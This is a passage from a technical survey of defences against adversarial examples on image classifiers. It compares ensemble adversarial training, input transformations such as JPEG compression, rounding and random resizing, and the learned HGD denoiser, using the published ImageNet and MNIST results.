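Single-step training had made FGSM almost useless against architectures A and C. One fixed source, which adds decoupling but little variety, brought nearly all of the gain for A and about four fifths of it for C. Masking was milder in B and D. One fixed source helped B a little and made D worse, but three sources raised D's average accuracy over the 12 attacks from 76.5% to 84.4%. These results roughly fit the idea that decoupling works by preventing gradient masking, since it would then do little for a network with little masking. Four architectures on an easy dataset are limited evidence, but they support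 the paper's explanation and also show that variety sometimes matters.

### Less gradient masking, but no white-box robustness

Tramèr and colleagues attributed the large drop in white-box Step-LL accuracy with four sources to the training mixture. A quarter of the adversarial examples came from the network itself, compared with a third when there were three sources. Part of the drop probably reflects an improvement, because much of the single-step-trained network's 73.4% accuracy came from misleading gradients, and Step-LL becomes a better attack as the gradients become more informative.

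The loss ratios support this. On Inception v3, single-step training had reduced Step-LL's share of the multi-step loss from 19% to 7%. After ensemble training, the share was 13% with three sources and 18% with four, which is close to the standard network's 19%. On Inception ResNet v2, it rose from 8% to 14%, compared with 17% for the standard network. The two-step version of Step-LL was also a stronger attack on the ensemble-trained networks than R+Step-LL, so the gradient at the original image was again more useful than a random direction.

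Ensemble adversarial training also changed which attack was most damaging. For the Inception v3 model trained on single-step attacks, accuracy was 14.2 percentage points higher under the white-box Step-LL attack than under the worst transfer attack, a sign of gradient masking. Ensemble training with three sources reduced the gap to 4 points. With four sources, the white-box attack was more damaging than the transfer attacks, as a white-box attack should be.

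Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how much room for adversarial examples there was around an image. For each of 500 correctly classified images they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible, up to 100, that used the full budget and fooled the network. Perpendicular perturbations cannot all point along the gradient. The squared cosines of their angles to any one direction add up to at most 1, so if k of them are equally well aligned with the sign of the gradient, each has a cosine of at most

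1/√k

On a linear model with weights of equal size, each of 100 such perturbations would have a tenth of the effect of FGSM. A network that fails on all 100 is therefore vulnerable to perturbations much less aligned with the gradient than FGSM's.

For the standard Inception v3, the search found more than 50 perpendicular adversarial perturbations for 30% of the images. The single-step-trained network gave an odd result at budgets of 10/256 and above, with none found for about 80% of the images and 90 or more for most of the others. For the network ensemble-trained with three source models, only a small fraction of images had many. The search starts from the network's gradient, so it may find nothing only because the gradient points the wrong way, which probably explains many of the 80%. The result for the ensemble-trained network is easier to believe because its gradients were more informative.

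Tramèr and colleagues state that ensemble adversarial training does not protect a network from an attacker who has its weights and uses R+Step-LL or the multi-step version of Step-LL. They omitted the figures but said the error rates were similar to those of the single-step-trained Inception v3, which had kept 35.2% accuracy under R+Step-LL and 1.5% under the multi-step attack. So a network that was 66% accurate against the worst of 20 transfer attacks was probably wrong almost every time when the attacker had its weights and took several steps. They argued that when the attacker lacks the weights, multi-step attacks matter only if they transfer reliably, and in their tests these attacks did not.

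### What the theory guarantees

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that robustness to the training attacks should extend to new ones. It comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. Here the training data are adversarial examples from k fixed sources, with distributions A₁, …, Aₖ. The new data are the examples of some future attacker, with distribution A*. Let H be the set of all classifiers that training could produce, and N the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − p, every h in H satisfies

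| R̂(h) − R*(h) | ≤ disc(A₁…Aₖ, A*) + 2·C_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

R̂(h) is the average loss on the training examples, and R*(h) is the expected loss under the future attack. For simplicity, the theorem leaves out the clean images and the examples computed on the network itself. The last term shrinks as the number of examples grows. C_N(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well classifiers in H can fit random labels. It also tends to zero with enough data, but it can be very large for a deep network, which may be able to memorise its training set.

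The term that depends on the attacker is the discrepancy:

disc(A₁…Aₖ, A*) = (1/k) · Σᵢ sup over h₁, h₂ in H of | P_Aᵢ[h₁(x′) = h₂(x′)] − P_A*[h₁(x′) = h₂(x′)] |

The discrepancy compares how often two classifiers from H agree on examples from a training attack with how often they agree on examples from the future attack. For each training attack, it takes the largest difference over all pairs of classifiers, and then it averages these differences over the k training attacks. The discrepancy is small when the future attack separates good classifiers from bad ones in much the same way as the training attacks did. The theorem does not require the perturbations to stay within a maximum-norm budget.

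Suppose that two networks in H agree on 95% of the examples from each training attack but on only 40% of those from a new attack. The discrepancy is then at least 0.55. If the loss is the error rate and a network gets 10% of its training examples wrong, the theorem's upper bound on its error under the new attack is at least 65%, before adding the other two terms.

The theorem holds for every future attack because a stronger attack has a larger discrepancy. It therefore can't rule out that a stronger attack exists. Tramèr and colleagues say informally that the future attack must not be "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training. But a defender can't check this in advance, since the future attack is unknown.

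Networks this flexible pose a further problem. If a network can tell the images of two attacks apart, H probably contains two classifiers that agree on nearly all images from one attack and disagree on nearly all from the other. The discrepancy is then close to 1, and the theorem allows any error rate up to 100%. The theorem makes the idea behind the method precise but guarantees very little about any particular ImageNet network. Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger guarantees out of reach at this scale and relied on their experiments. Much stronger transfer attacks appeared later, as they acknowledged in a 2020 revision of the paper.

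### Why other researchers measured themselves against it

Ensemble adversarial training became the reference defence partly because there was so little else for ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, list only two earlier attempts to defend ImageNet classifiers, the single-step training of Kurakin and colleagues and ensemble adversarial training, and note that both had error rates of 99% against strong multi-step white-box attacks. Adversarial training with PGD had worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but according to Kannan and colleagues nobody had scaled it to ImageNet before they did so in March 2018. They still described ensemble adversarial training as the state of the art against black-box attacks, citing the 66.6% of the four-source Inception v3. (Kurakin and Goodfellow were also co-authors of the ensemble paper, so this was not an outside endorsement.)

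Results on ImageNet also carried more weight than results on MNIST because Tramèr and colleagues found that a simple denoising step did about as well on MNIST as the best adversarial training, and they knew of no comparably simple step for ImageNet. In an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly black or white and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. If every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 before classification, a perturbation of at most 0.3 can change only those 6%. With this rounding step, an ordinary network was at least 88.6% accurate under white-box I-FGSM without adversarial training, similar to the accuracy of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Both defences were also easy to evade with changes slightly outside the perturbation budget. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20° before running I-FGSM, the accuracy of both networks fell to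 65%, and changing five more pixels per image brought it below 50%.

Another reason was that they specified exactly what the attacker was assumed to know, with formal definitions of the white-box attacker and of the black-box attacker with and without queries. Even the black-box attacker without queries knows the network's architecture and training procedure, including the defence and the architectures of the fixed source models.

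The results in the ImageNet table are for this attacker, with the extra advantage that the holdout models were trained on the same data as the target. This definition of the attacker was much more demanding than the oblivious attacker assumed in many denoising papers. It was also broader than the test, because it allowed the attacker to train a defended network and use it as the source model, whereas all the holdout models were undefended.

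Tramèr and colleagues described how an attacker who can query the network might proceed, but they did not test such attacks. If the network returns its confidence in each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the confidence changes. For Inception v3, this takes more than 268,000 queries per image, so it helps that R+FGSM needs only one gradient. This way of estimating the gradient doesn't work if the network returns only a label.

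Tramèr and colleagues also published the weights of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 after it had won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences. Researchers could then compare new defences with the network, and attack it with full knowledge of its weights, without spending weeks training their own on 50 machines. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues called ensemble adversarial training the state of the art. They downloaded the network, attacked it using its weights, and compared it with defences that transform the image before classification.

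## Fixed and random transformations of the input (2016 to 2017)

Ensemble adversarial training required hundreds of passes through ImageNet on 50 machines. Changing the image before classification seemed to require far less computation. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, recommended JPEG compression because most operating systems already support it and it requires no knowledge of the model or the attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, described rounding pixel values as almost no extra work, since it only adds a filter in front of a trained classifier. The same filter can be used with an adversarially trained network, which combines the two defences.

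Transforming the input as a defence depends on adversarial perturbations being fragile. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) measured how often a transformation undid an attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of examples from multi-step attacks, but a smaller share of FGSM examples. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and I-FGSM examples. FGSM examples, which also transfer better between models, are probably less closely fitted to one exact image.

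### JPEG compression and median filtering

JPEG compression separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution, and describes each small block of the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. This rounding should remove most fine-grained noise, and *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the loss of fine detail was the main reason compression helped.

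Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that JPG compression helped only against very small perturbations. They tested it on an older ImageNet network that was 58% accurate on clean images, using an attack that did not account for the compression.

| FGSM budget | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
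| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

They also took the changes that compression had made to each image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels, and added them to the adversarial image. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy was 7% with the shuffled changes, compared with 48% with compression, so disturbing the image by the same amount is not enough to produce the same accuracy.

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood, for example a 2×2 window. It removes isolated wrong pixels well. Xu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with 100 images per attack, again with an oblivious attacker. Against an attack that made large changes to fewer than 1% of the pixels, accuracy rose from 0% to 85%. Against FGSM, which changes every pixel, it rose only from 1% to 22%, even though the perturbation was only about 2/255.

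The filter also did well (81% to 84%) against the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises Euclidean distance. This multi-step attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer, instead of changing the image up to a fixed limit. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the examples are easy to undo because the changes are so small. An attacker who expected a filter could change the image more. DeepFool, another multi-step attack, also looks for a minimal change, and much of the evidence for the more elaborate transformations below comes from these two attacks.

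### Why rounding works on digits

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With b bits and values from 0 to 1, the new value is

round(x · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Rounding pixel values to one bit leaves only 0 and 1, and rounding to three bits leaves eight levels. This removes a perturbation unless it pushes a pixel value across a rounding threshold, in which case the change grows to a full step between levels.

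On MNIST, rounding each pixel to one bit is enough to remove most of an attacker's changes. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a value of 0.1 can rise only to 0.4, which still rounds to 0. Tramèr and colleagues found that only 6% of pixels, or about 47 of the 784 in a digit, are close enough to the threshold to cross it.

The position of those 47 pixels matters as much as their number. Most are presumably at the edges of pen strokes, where flipping them makes a line slightly thicker or thinner. Xu and colleagues ran a Carlini–Wagner attack that could choose its pixels freely. It changed 37 to 47 pixels on average, depending on the target class, and reduced accuracy with the rounding filter to 0%.

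The 88.6% accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues measured with rounding may also be too high. Rounding has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps, so its gradient gives an attacker no information and the attacker has to use a substitute. Tramèr and colleagues do not say which substitute they used, if any. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) tested rounding with an ordinary network published by Mądry and colleagues and measured only 74.6% accuracy under attack.

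Still, rounding takes one line of code and comes close to adversarial training, which is an awkward result for adversarial training. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also concluded that the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was not much better than rounding. Xu and colleagues measured 87.6% for rounding and 14.8% for PGD training at a budget of 0.4, but that comparison was unfair to PGD training because the network had trained at a budget of 0.3, and the attacker knew its weights but did not know about the rounding.

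The 20° rotation that weakened both rounding and PGD training moves whole strokes and changes many pixels from black to white, which exceeds the perturbation budget, although people can still read the digit. Both networks classified more than 95% of the rotated digits correctly before the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues did not explain why I-FGSM then reduced accuracy so much more than it did on upright digits. One plausible reason is that rotated digits look unlike the training images, so the networks have less margin for error. Rotation also blends neighbouring pixels, which produces more grey values that an attacker can push across the rounding threshold.

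Rounding can also erase real differences between images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) constructed pairs of images that people labelled differently but that became identical after rounding, so the classifier confidently gave both the same label.

Xu and colleagues used such filters to detect attacks, by checking whether the classifier's answer changed much after filtering. They did not recommend any of the filters as a defence by itself. An attacker who knows about the one-bit filter can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51, and the filter will turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

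### Why it fails on photographs

Photographs have pixel values all along the scale. Suppose the values are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the filter keeps three bits per colour channel, which gives seven thresholds. An attacker with a budget of 16/256 = 0.0625 can push any value within 0.0625 of a threshold across it, and those values make up 7 × 0.125 = 87.5% of the range. Each value that crosses then changes by 1/7, or 0.143, more than twice the budget. With one bit per channel, only 12.5% of the values could cross, but the photograph would have only eight colours.

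Xu and colleagues found similar results in practice. With four bits, ImageNet accuracy was 5% under FGSM and 4% under I-FGSM, at perturbation budgets of only 1/255 to 2/255.

### Rebuilding the image

Guo and colleagues tested three simple transformations (three-bit rounding, JPEG compression and cropping) and two that rebuild the image. Their cropping defence takes 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges them, and averages the classifier's predictions. This moves and rescales the perturbation but is not meant to remove it.

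Total-variance minimisation drops about half of the pixel values at random and looks for a smooth image z that fits the rest:

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for the values kept and 0 for those dropped, and ⊙ multiplies value by value. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. In a flat row of 100 pixels, a perturbation that alternates between +16/256 and −16/256 adds 99 × 0.125 ≈ 12.4 to the total variation, whereas a single sharp edge from black to white adds 1. Smoothing therefore removes the perturbation long before the edge. It also damages real texture, which looks much like the perturbation.

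Image quilting goes further and replaces every pixel the attacker has changed. It swaps each 5×5 patch of the input for a similar one from a database of a million patches, all taken from clean ImageNet photographs, and hides the seams. In most of the experiments, it picked at random among the ten most similar patches. The attacker can influence the result only by changing which database patches are similar to the input.

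Guo and colleagues ran FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and a Carlini–Wagner attack. They measured a perturbation's size as its Euclidean length divided by the image's, and most of their figures are for a ratio of 0.06. For FGSM this ratio is ε divided by the root-mean-square pixel value, so if that value is 0.5, a ratio of 0.06 means ε = 0.03, about half of 16/256.

In their first experiment, the attacker had the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 but didn't know about the transformation. They called this "gray-box", but it is an oblivious attack. Accuracy under attack was 40% to 60% with cropping and 30% to 40% with total-variance minimisation or quilting, compared with 76% for the undefended network on clean images.

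Retraining the network on transformed images greatly improved its accuracy under attack. With quilting, a retrained ResNet-50 was 70.1% accurate on clean images and 64% to 66% under all four attacks. But the attacks were still generated using the original ResNet-50, so the attacker now knew neither the transformation nor the retrained weights. When the attacker had those weights, the network was at most about 50% accurate with the best transformations, and JPEG compression and three-bit rounding were weak defences.

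The defences with the best results lost much of the appeal of input transformations. They required training a network on ImageNet, and for every test image the defender had to solve an optimisation problem, search a million patches or run the classifier 30 times.

### The comparison with ensemble adversarial training

Guo and colleagues directly compared their own retrained ResNet-50 networks with the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had published. The ratio was again 0.06.

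| Attack | Cropping | Total-variance minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| I-FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations score much better than ensemble adversarial training against every multi-step attack, but the attacks were not equally informed. The last column shows a white-box attack, in which the attacker knew everything about the ensemble-trained network. The other three show an oblivious attack, in which the attacker knew the network's weights but not the transformation applied to its input. Guo and colleagues, who describe the transformations as 18 to 24 times more robust under DeepFool, acknowledged that this favoured their defences, though they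 called the difference small. They also argued that ensemble adversarial training had an advantage of its own because it trains on a known type of attack.

The table does show how badly the ensemble-trained network performs when an attacker has its weights and takes several steps. It scores 5.1% under I-FGSM, which is about as bad as Tramèr and colleagues had suggested when they admitted the weakness without giving figures.

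Transfer attacks would allow a fairer comparison, since ensemble adversarial training is designed to resist them. Guo and colleagues' best combination, a retrained Inception v4 with cropping, total-variance minimisation and quilting, was 75.1% accurate on clean images and 70.4% to 71.5% accurate on attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was 79.8% accurate on clean images and 73.0% accurate under the worst of 20 transfer attacks, at roughly twice the perturbation size. The attacks differ too much to rank the two defences, but these results don't suggest that the transformations were better.

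Guo and colleagues expected their two main defences to hold up even if the attacker knew about them, because both make random choices and neither has a usable gradient. They left attacks designed for these defences to future work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reproduced their original results with an Inception v3, so the measurements were sound, but white-box attacks then overcame both the randomness and the lack of a usable gradient. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) described defence by input transformation as unsuccessful so far.

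### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that needs no retraining. It resizes a 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black background of 331×331 pixels. An image of 330 pixels fits in 2 × 2 = 4 positions and one of 299 pixels in 33 × 33 = 1,089. Across all sizes, there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

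The perturbation remains in the image but is no longer aligned with the network as the attacker computed. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7 percentage points for an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 and by 0.8 for the ensemble-trained version.

Xie and colleagues tested both versions with and without the random layers, so the results show what each part contributed. They used 5,000 test images that every network classified correctly, which makes their figures higher than those of Tramèr and colleagues. In the first two rows of the table, the attacker ignores the random layers. In the last two, which cover 500 of the images, the attacker knows about the layers and tries to fool 21 chosen patterns at once. FGSM has a budget of 10/255.

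| Attack | Neither defence | Random layers only | Ensemble training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, oblivious to the layers | 61.2% | 71.3% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, oblivious to the layers | 0.3% | 97.7% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| FGSM on 21 patterns | – | 64.5% | – | 87.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner on 21 patterns | – | 68.3% | – | 86.1% |

When the attacker is oblivious, ensemble adversarial training provides most of the protection against FGSM, and the random layers provide nearly all of the protection against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

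The results change when the attacker takes the random layers into account. Under FGSM, the ordinary network was 62.9% accurate on the 21 patterns the attacker had chosen and 64.5% accurate on random ones, so randomness added almost nothing. Randomness still helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the random layers alone now gave 68.3%, and ensemble adversarial training added about 18 points. A perturbation that has to work for many patterns may be less closely fitted to any one of them, and so more like the transferred examples used in ensemble adversarial training.

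Xie and colleagues called this a very strong attack and considered it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 patterns together. This is true, but an attacker doesn't need all of them. Attacking 21 patterns was enough to reduce the accuracy of the ordinary network from 97.7% to 68.3%.

They also tried to separate the effects of resizing and padding by letting each change the image by only one pixel. In the padding test, the attacker prepared for three of the four possible positions and the defence used the fourth. An ordinary Inception v3 was 70.2% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Resizing from 330 to 331 pixels gave 97.8%, but the attacker had not prepared for the resized image, so the gap is weak evidence of which operation is better. In both tests, an imperceptible shift was enough to spoil most of the Carlini–Wagner examples. Under FGSM at 10/255, however, the same network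 was only 38.8% accurate with padding and 51.0% with resizing.

Xie and colleagues combined random layers with the ensemble-trained network and entered the result in a 2017 defence competition, where it finished second to a learned denoiser.

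## A learned denoiser measured against ensemble adversarial training (December 2017)

In December 2017, Liao and colleagues published a paper on the learned denoiser that beat Xie and colleagues' entry. They trained a neural network to clean images, using adversarial images paired with their clean originals, whereas JPEG compression, median filters and image quilting follow fixed procedures. On ImageNet, they reported higher accuracy with the denoiser than with ensemble adversarial training under every attack they tried.

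Learned denoisers were three years old by then. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, in front of a digit classifier. The autoencoder removed much of the adversarial noise, even when trained only on images with random noise. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together, as a single network, the attack needed smaller perturbations than against the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite this work for its autoencoder but didn't attack their own denoiser in the same way.

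### A network that predicts the perturbation

Liao and colleagues first tried a convolutional autoencoder. Compressing a photograph loses much more than compressing a digit, and Inception v3's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They then switched to a U-net, which works in three stages:

1. Fourteen convolutional layers turn the image into feature maps and halve the resolution four times along the way.
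2. Eleven more layers enlarge the maps again. At each scale they also receive the map of the same size from the first stage, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the coarsest level.
3. A final layer turns the result into an estimate d̂ of the attacker's perturbation, with one number per pixel value.

The system then subtracts this estimate from the adversarial image x′:

x̂ = D(x′) = x′ − d̂

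An output of zero from the U-net leaves the image unchanged, so the network doesn't have to reproduce the image itself. With a U-net in front of it, Inception v3 was 75.3% accurate on clean images.

For training, Liao and colleagues took 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each class, and made seven adversarial versions of each. The perturbation budgets were random whole numbers from 1 to 16 out of 255, the scale used in the rest of this section. The source models were Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. Four of the versions came from FGSM, computed on each model separately and on all three together. The other three came from I-FGSM with two, four and eight steps, computed on all three models together.

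These attacks require 48 gradients per photograph, or about 1.4 million in total, only slightly more than one for every image in ImageNet's training set. Multi-step attacks were practical because the source models never changed, so Liao and colleagues had to compute each adversarial image only once.

Unlike ensemble adversarial training, the denoiser's training uses no adversarial examples generated against the system being trained. The denoiser therefore can't lower its training loss by making the attacks weaker, but its training also includes no attacks on the denoiser and classifier together.

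### Cleaner pixels, the same mistakes

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to compare its output with the clean image, pixel by pixel:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Liao and colleagues call a network trained this way a pixel-guided denoiser. They tested it on two attacks at ε = 16. One was FGSM computed on the undefended Inception v3, and the other was four-step I-FGSM computed on Inception v3 and the other two source models together. The table gives averages over both attacks.

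| In front of Inception v3 | Distance from the clean image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but the classifier was no more accurate than it was without a defence. The classifier got more than twice as many of the autoencoder's images right as the U-net's, even though the autoencoder's images were more than twice as far from the clean ones.

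To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the denoised image changed the response of each layer of the classifier. If f_l(x) is the output of layer l for the clean image, the relative change is

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

They averaged this over 30 adversarial images. The pixel-guided denoiser clearly reduced the perturbation in the pixels, but the remainder grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was almost as large as the change caused by the untreated adversarial image, and much larger than the change caused by random noise. Liao and colleagues call this growth the error amplification effect.

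The linear model shows how this can happen. The attack on that model lowered an image's score by 16.8, from 8 to −8.8. Suppose a denoiser removes exactly half of the perturbation at every pixel. This halves the pixel error, but the remaining perturbation still points in the most damaging direction. It lowers the score by 8.4, to −0.4, so the answer is still wrong. Random noise as large as the original perturbation would move the score by only about 0.03. The direction of the remaining error therefore matters much more than its size, but the pixel loss measures only size.

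The pixel-guided denoiser removed too little of the perturbation. Liao and colleagues plotted its estimate d̂ against the true perturbation d and fitted a line, d̂ = k·d, whose slope was below the ideal k = 1. In the supplement to their paper, they doubled the estimate, which brought k close to 1. Accuracy under the two attacks rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, while clean accuracy fell to 73.7%. Removing too little was therefore a large part of the problem, but correcting it still left accuracy well below that of a denoiser trained with a different loss.

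### Training on the classifier's response

The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) uses the same U-net and the same training images. Its loss compares the classifier's responses to the two images instead of the images themselves:

L = ‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

The classifier's weights stay fixed during training, but the gradient passes back through the classifier to the denoiser, so the denoiser learns which errors the classifier is sensitive to. An error that hardly changes the classifier's response adds almost nothing to the loss, even if it is easy to see.

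Liao and colleagues tried three versions. The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the classifier's last convolutional layer. The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits, the 1,000 class scores that the classifier converts to probabilities. Only the label-guided denoiser needs labelled images, because it uses the ordinary classification loss, L(f(D(x′)), y), where y is the correct class.

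The change at the top layer was much smaller with the logit-guided denoiser than with the pixel-guided one, and close to the change caused by random noise. Liao and colleagues used the logit-guided denoiser for most of their later tests.

Later work on a different problem supports their choice of loss. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained denoisers to remove random Gaussian noise that the defender adds. Their system classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, they can prove that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length would change it. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's answer gave higher provable accuracy than denoisers trained on pixel error. So pixel error is a poor training target even when the noise is random.

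### The direct comparison

Liao and colleagues tested all versions on the same 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They compared them with an ensemble-trained Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues had published. Each figure under attack averages the results for FGSM and four-step I-FGSM. The "white-box" attacks are the two from the previous table. The black-box attacks use Inception v4, which neither defence had used in training.

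| Defence of Inception v3 | Clean | "White-box", ε = 4 | "White-box", ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| HGD, feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| HGD, logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
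| HGD, label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

All three versions of HGD did better than ensemble adversarial training in all four attack columns. The logit-guided version led by 11.2 percentage points under the "white-box" attacks at ε = 16 and by 10.2 points under the black-box attacks, and it lowered clean accuracy by only half a point.

The "white-box" attacks on HGD are really oblivious attacks, as Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote, because the attacker has the weights of the undefended Inception v3 but does not know about the denoiser. For the ensemble-trained network, the same images are transfer attacks, because the attacker has none of its weights. The attacker therefore knows slightly more about the HGD system, which contains the attacked classifier, than about the ensemble-trained network.

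HGD's training data gave it a bigger advantage. Its training set included FGSM on Inception v3 and four-step I-FGSM on the three models together, applied to photographs other than the test ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained their network only on single-step examples. The "white-box" columns therefore partly measure how closely each defence's training matched the test.

The label-guided denoiser probably learned something specific to these attacks. After denoising, the classifier was 75.8% accurate on adversarial images at ε = 4, compared with 74.9% on clean images. The difference is only 0.9 points, but it resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found.

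### Attacks from a model new to both defences

The Inception v4 columns are a fairer comparison, because both defences face a new source model and the attacker takes account of neither. Liao and colleagues themselves thought black-box robustness more desirable, since they considered white-box attacks less likely in practice. The supplement lists the two attacks separately:

| Attack computed on Inception v4 | No defence | Ensemble adversarial training | HGD, logit-guided |
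|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 60.3% | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| I-FGSM (4 steps), ε = 4 | 62.1% | 73.4% | 74.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 16 | 47.4% | 57.3% | 74.0% |
| I-FGSM (4 steps), ε = 16 | 34.7% | 66.6% | 70.4% |

HGD is ahead in every row, but most of its lead at ε = 16 comes from FGSM, where it leads by 16.7 points, compared with 3.8 points under the four-step attack.

The 57.3% for ensemble adversarial training is hard to reconcile with the results of Tramèr and colleagues. Their 20 transfer attacks included FGSM computed on Inception v4 at almost the same budget, and both of their ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks were at least 66% accurate under all 20. The undefended network's accuracy was similar in the two papers, at 47.4% here and 48.8% under Tramèr and colleagues' worst attack. It is unclear why the ensemble-trained network did so much worse in the later test. If its accuracy under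 FGSM were 66%, HGD's average lead at ε = 16 would be about 6 points instead of 10.

The four-step attack lowered the undefended Inception v3's accuracy much more than FGSM did at ε = 16, although Tramèr and colleagues had found FGSM to be the stronger transfer attack. Each step Liao and colleagues used was a quarter of the perturbation budget, and such coarse steps may fit the perturbation less closely to its source model, which would help it transfer.

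A single holdout model is also a narrow test. Inception v4 is closely related to Inception v3, and HGD's training data included FGSM and four-step I-FGSM examples, though they were generated from other source models.

Neither attack uses everything a black-box attacker may know. Carlini and Wagner had described how an attacker who knows the training procedure can train a copy of the defence on different data, attack the copy, and use the resulting examples against the real system. HGD is fairly easy to copy, because Liao and colleagues trained their denoisers on six GPUs with 30,000 photographs, and anyone can download the classifier. Their tests did not include such an attack.

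### Attacks computed on several models together

In the supplement, Liao and colleagues also computed attacks on five models together: VGG-16, a 152-layer ResNet, Inception v2, Inception v4 and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2.

| Attack computed on five models | No defence | Ensemble adversarial training | HGD, logit-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 54.5% | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 16 | 33.6% | 50.2% | 70.5% |
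| I-FGSM (8 steps), ε = 4 | 53.0% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| I-FGSM (8 steps), ε = 16 | 22.8% | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The large margin that Liao and colleagues claim for HGD holds only under FGSM. Under the eight-step attack, HGD leads by only 1.6 points at ε = 4 and 0.1 points at ε = 16. One of that attack's five source models was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which probably made the attack harder for the ensemble-trained Inception v3 than one built on five ordinary networks would have been.

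The tie is the most informative result in the comparison because it occurred under the strongest transfer attack in these tests, the eight-step attack at ε = 16. This attack reduced HGD's accuracy by almost 17 points from its clean level. HGD's training set included eight-step I-FGSM, but apparently training on three models didn't fully prepare it for attacks from five others. Its large leads were mostly against single-step attacks, which a serious attacker has little reason to prefer when a multi-step attack transfers better.

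### Using both defences together

A denoiser can also protect an adversarially trained classifier. Liao and colleagues trained a logit-guided denoiser for the ensemble-trained Inception v3 and recomputed the "white-box" attacks to target this classifier. The four-step attack again used other models as well.

| System | Clean | "White-box", ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD and ordinary Inception v3 | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
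| Ensemble-trained Inception v3 alone | 76.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% |
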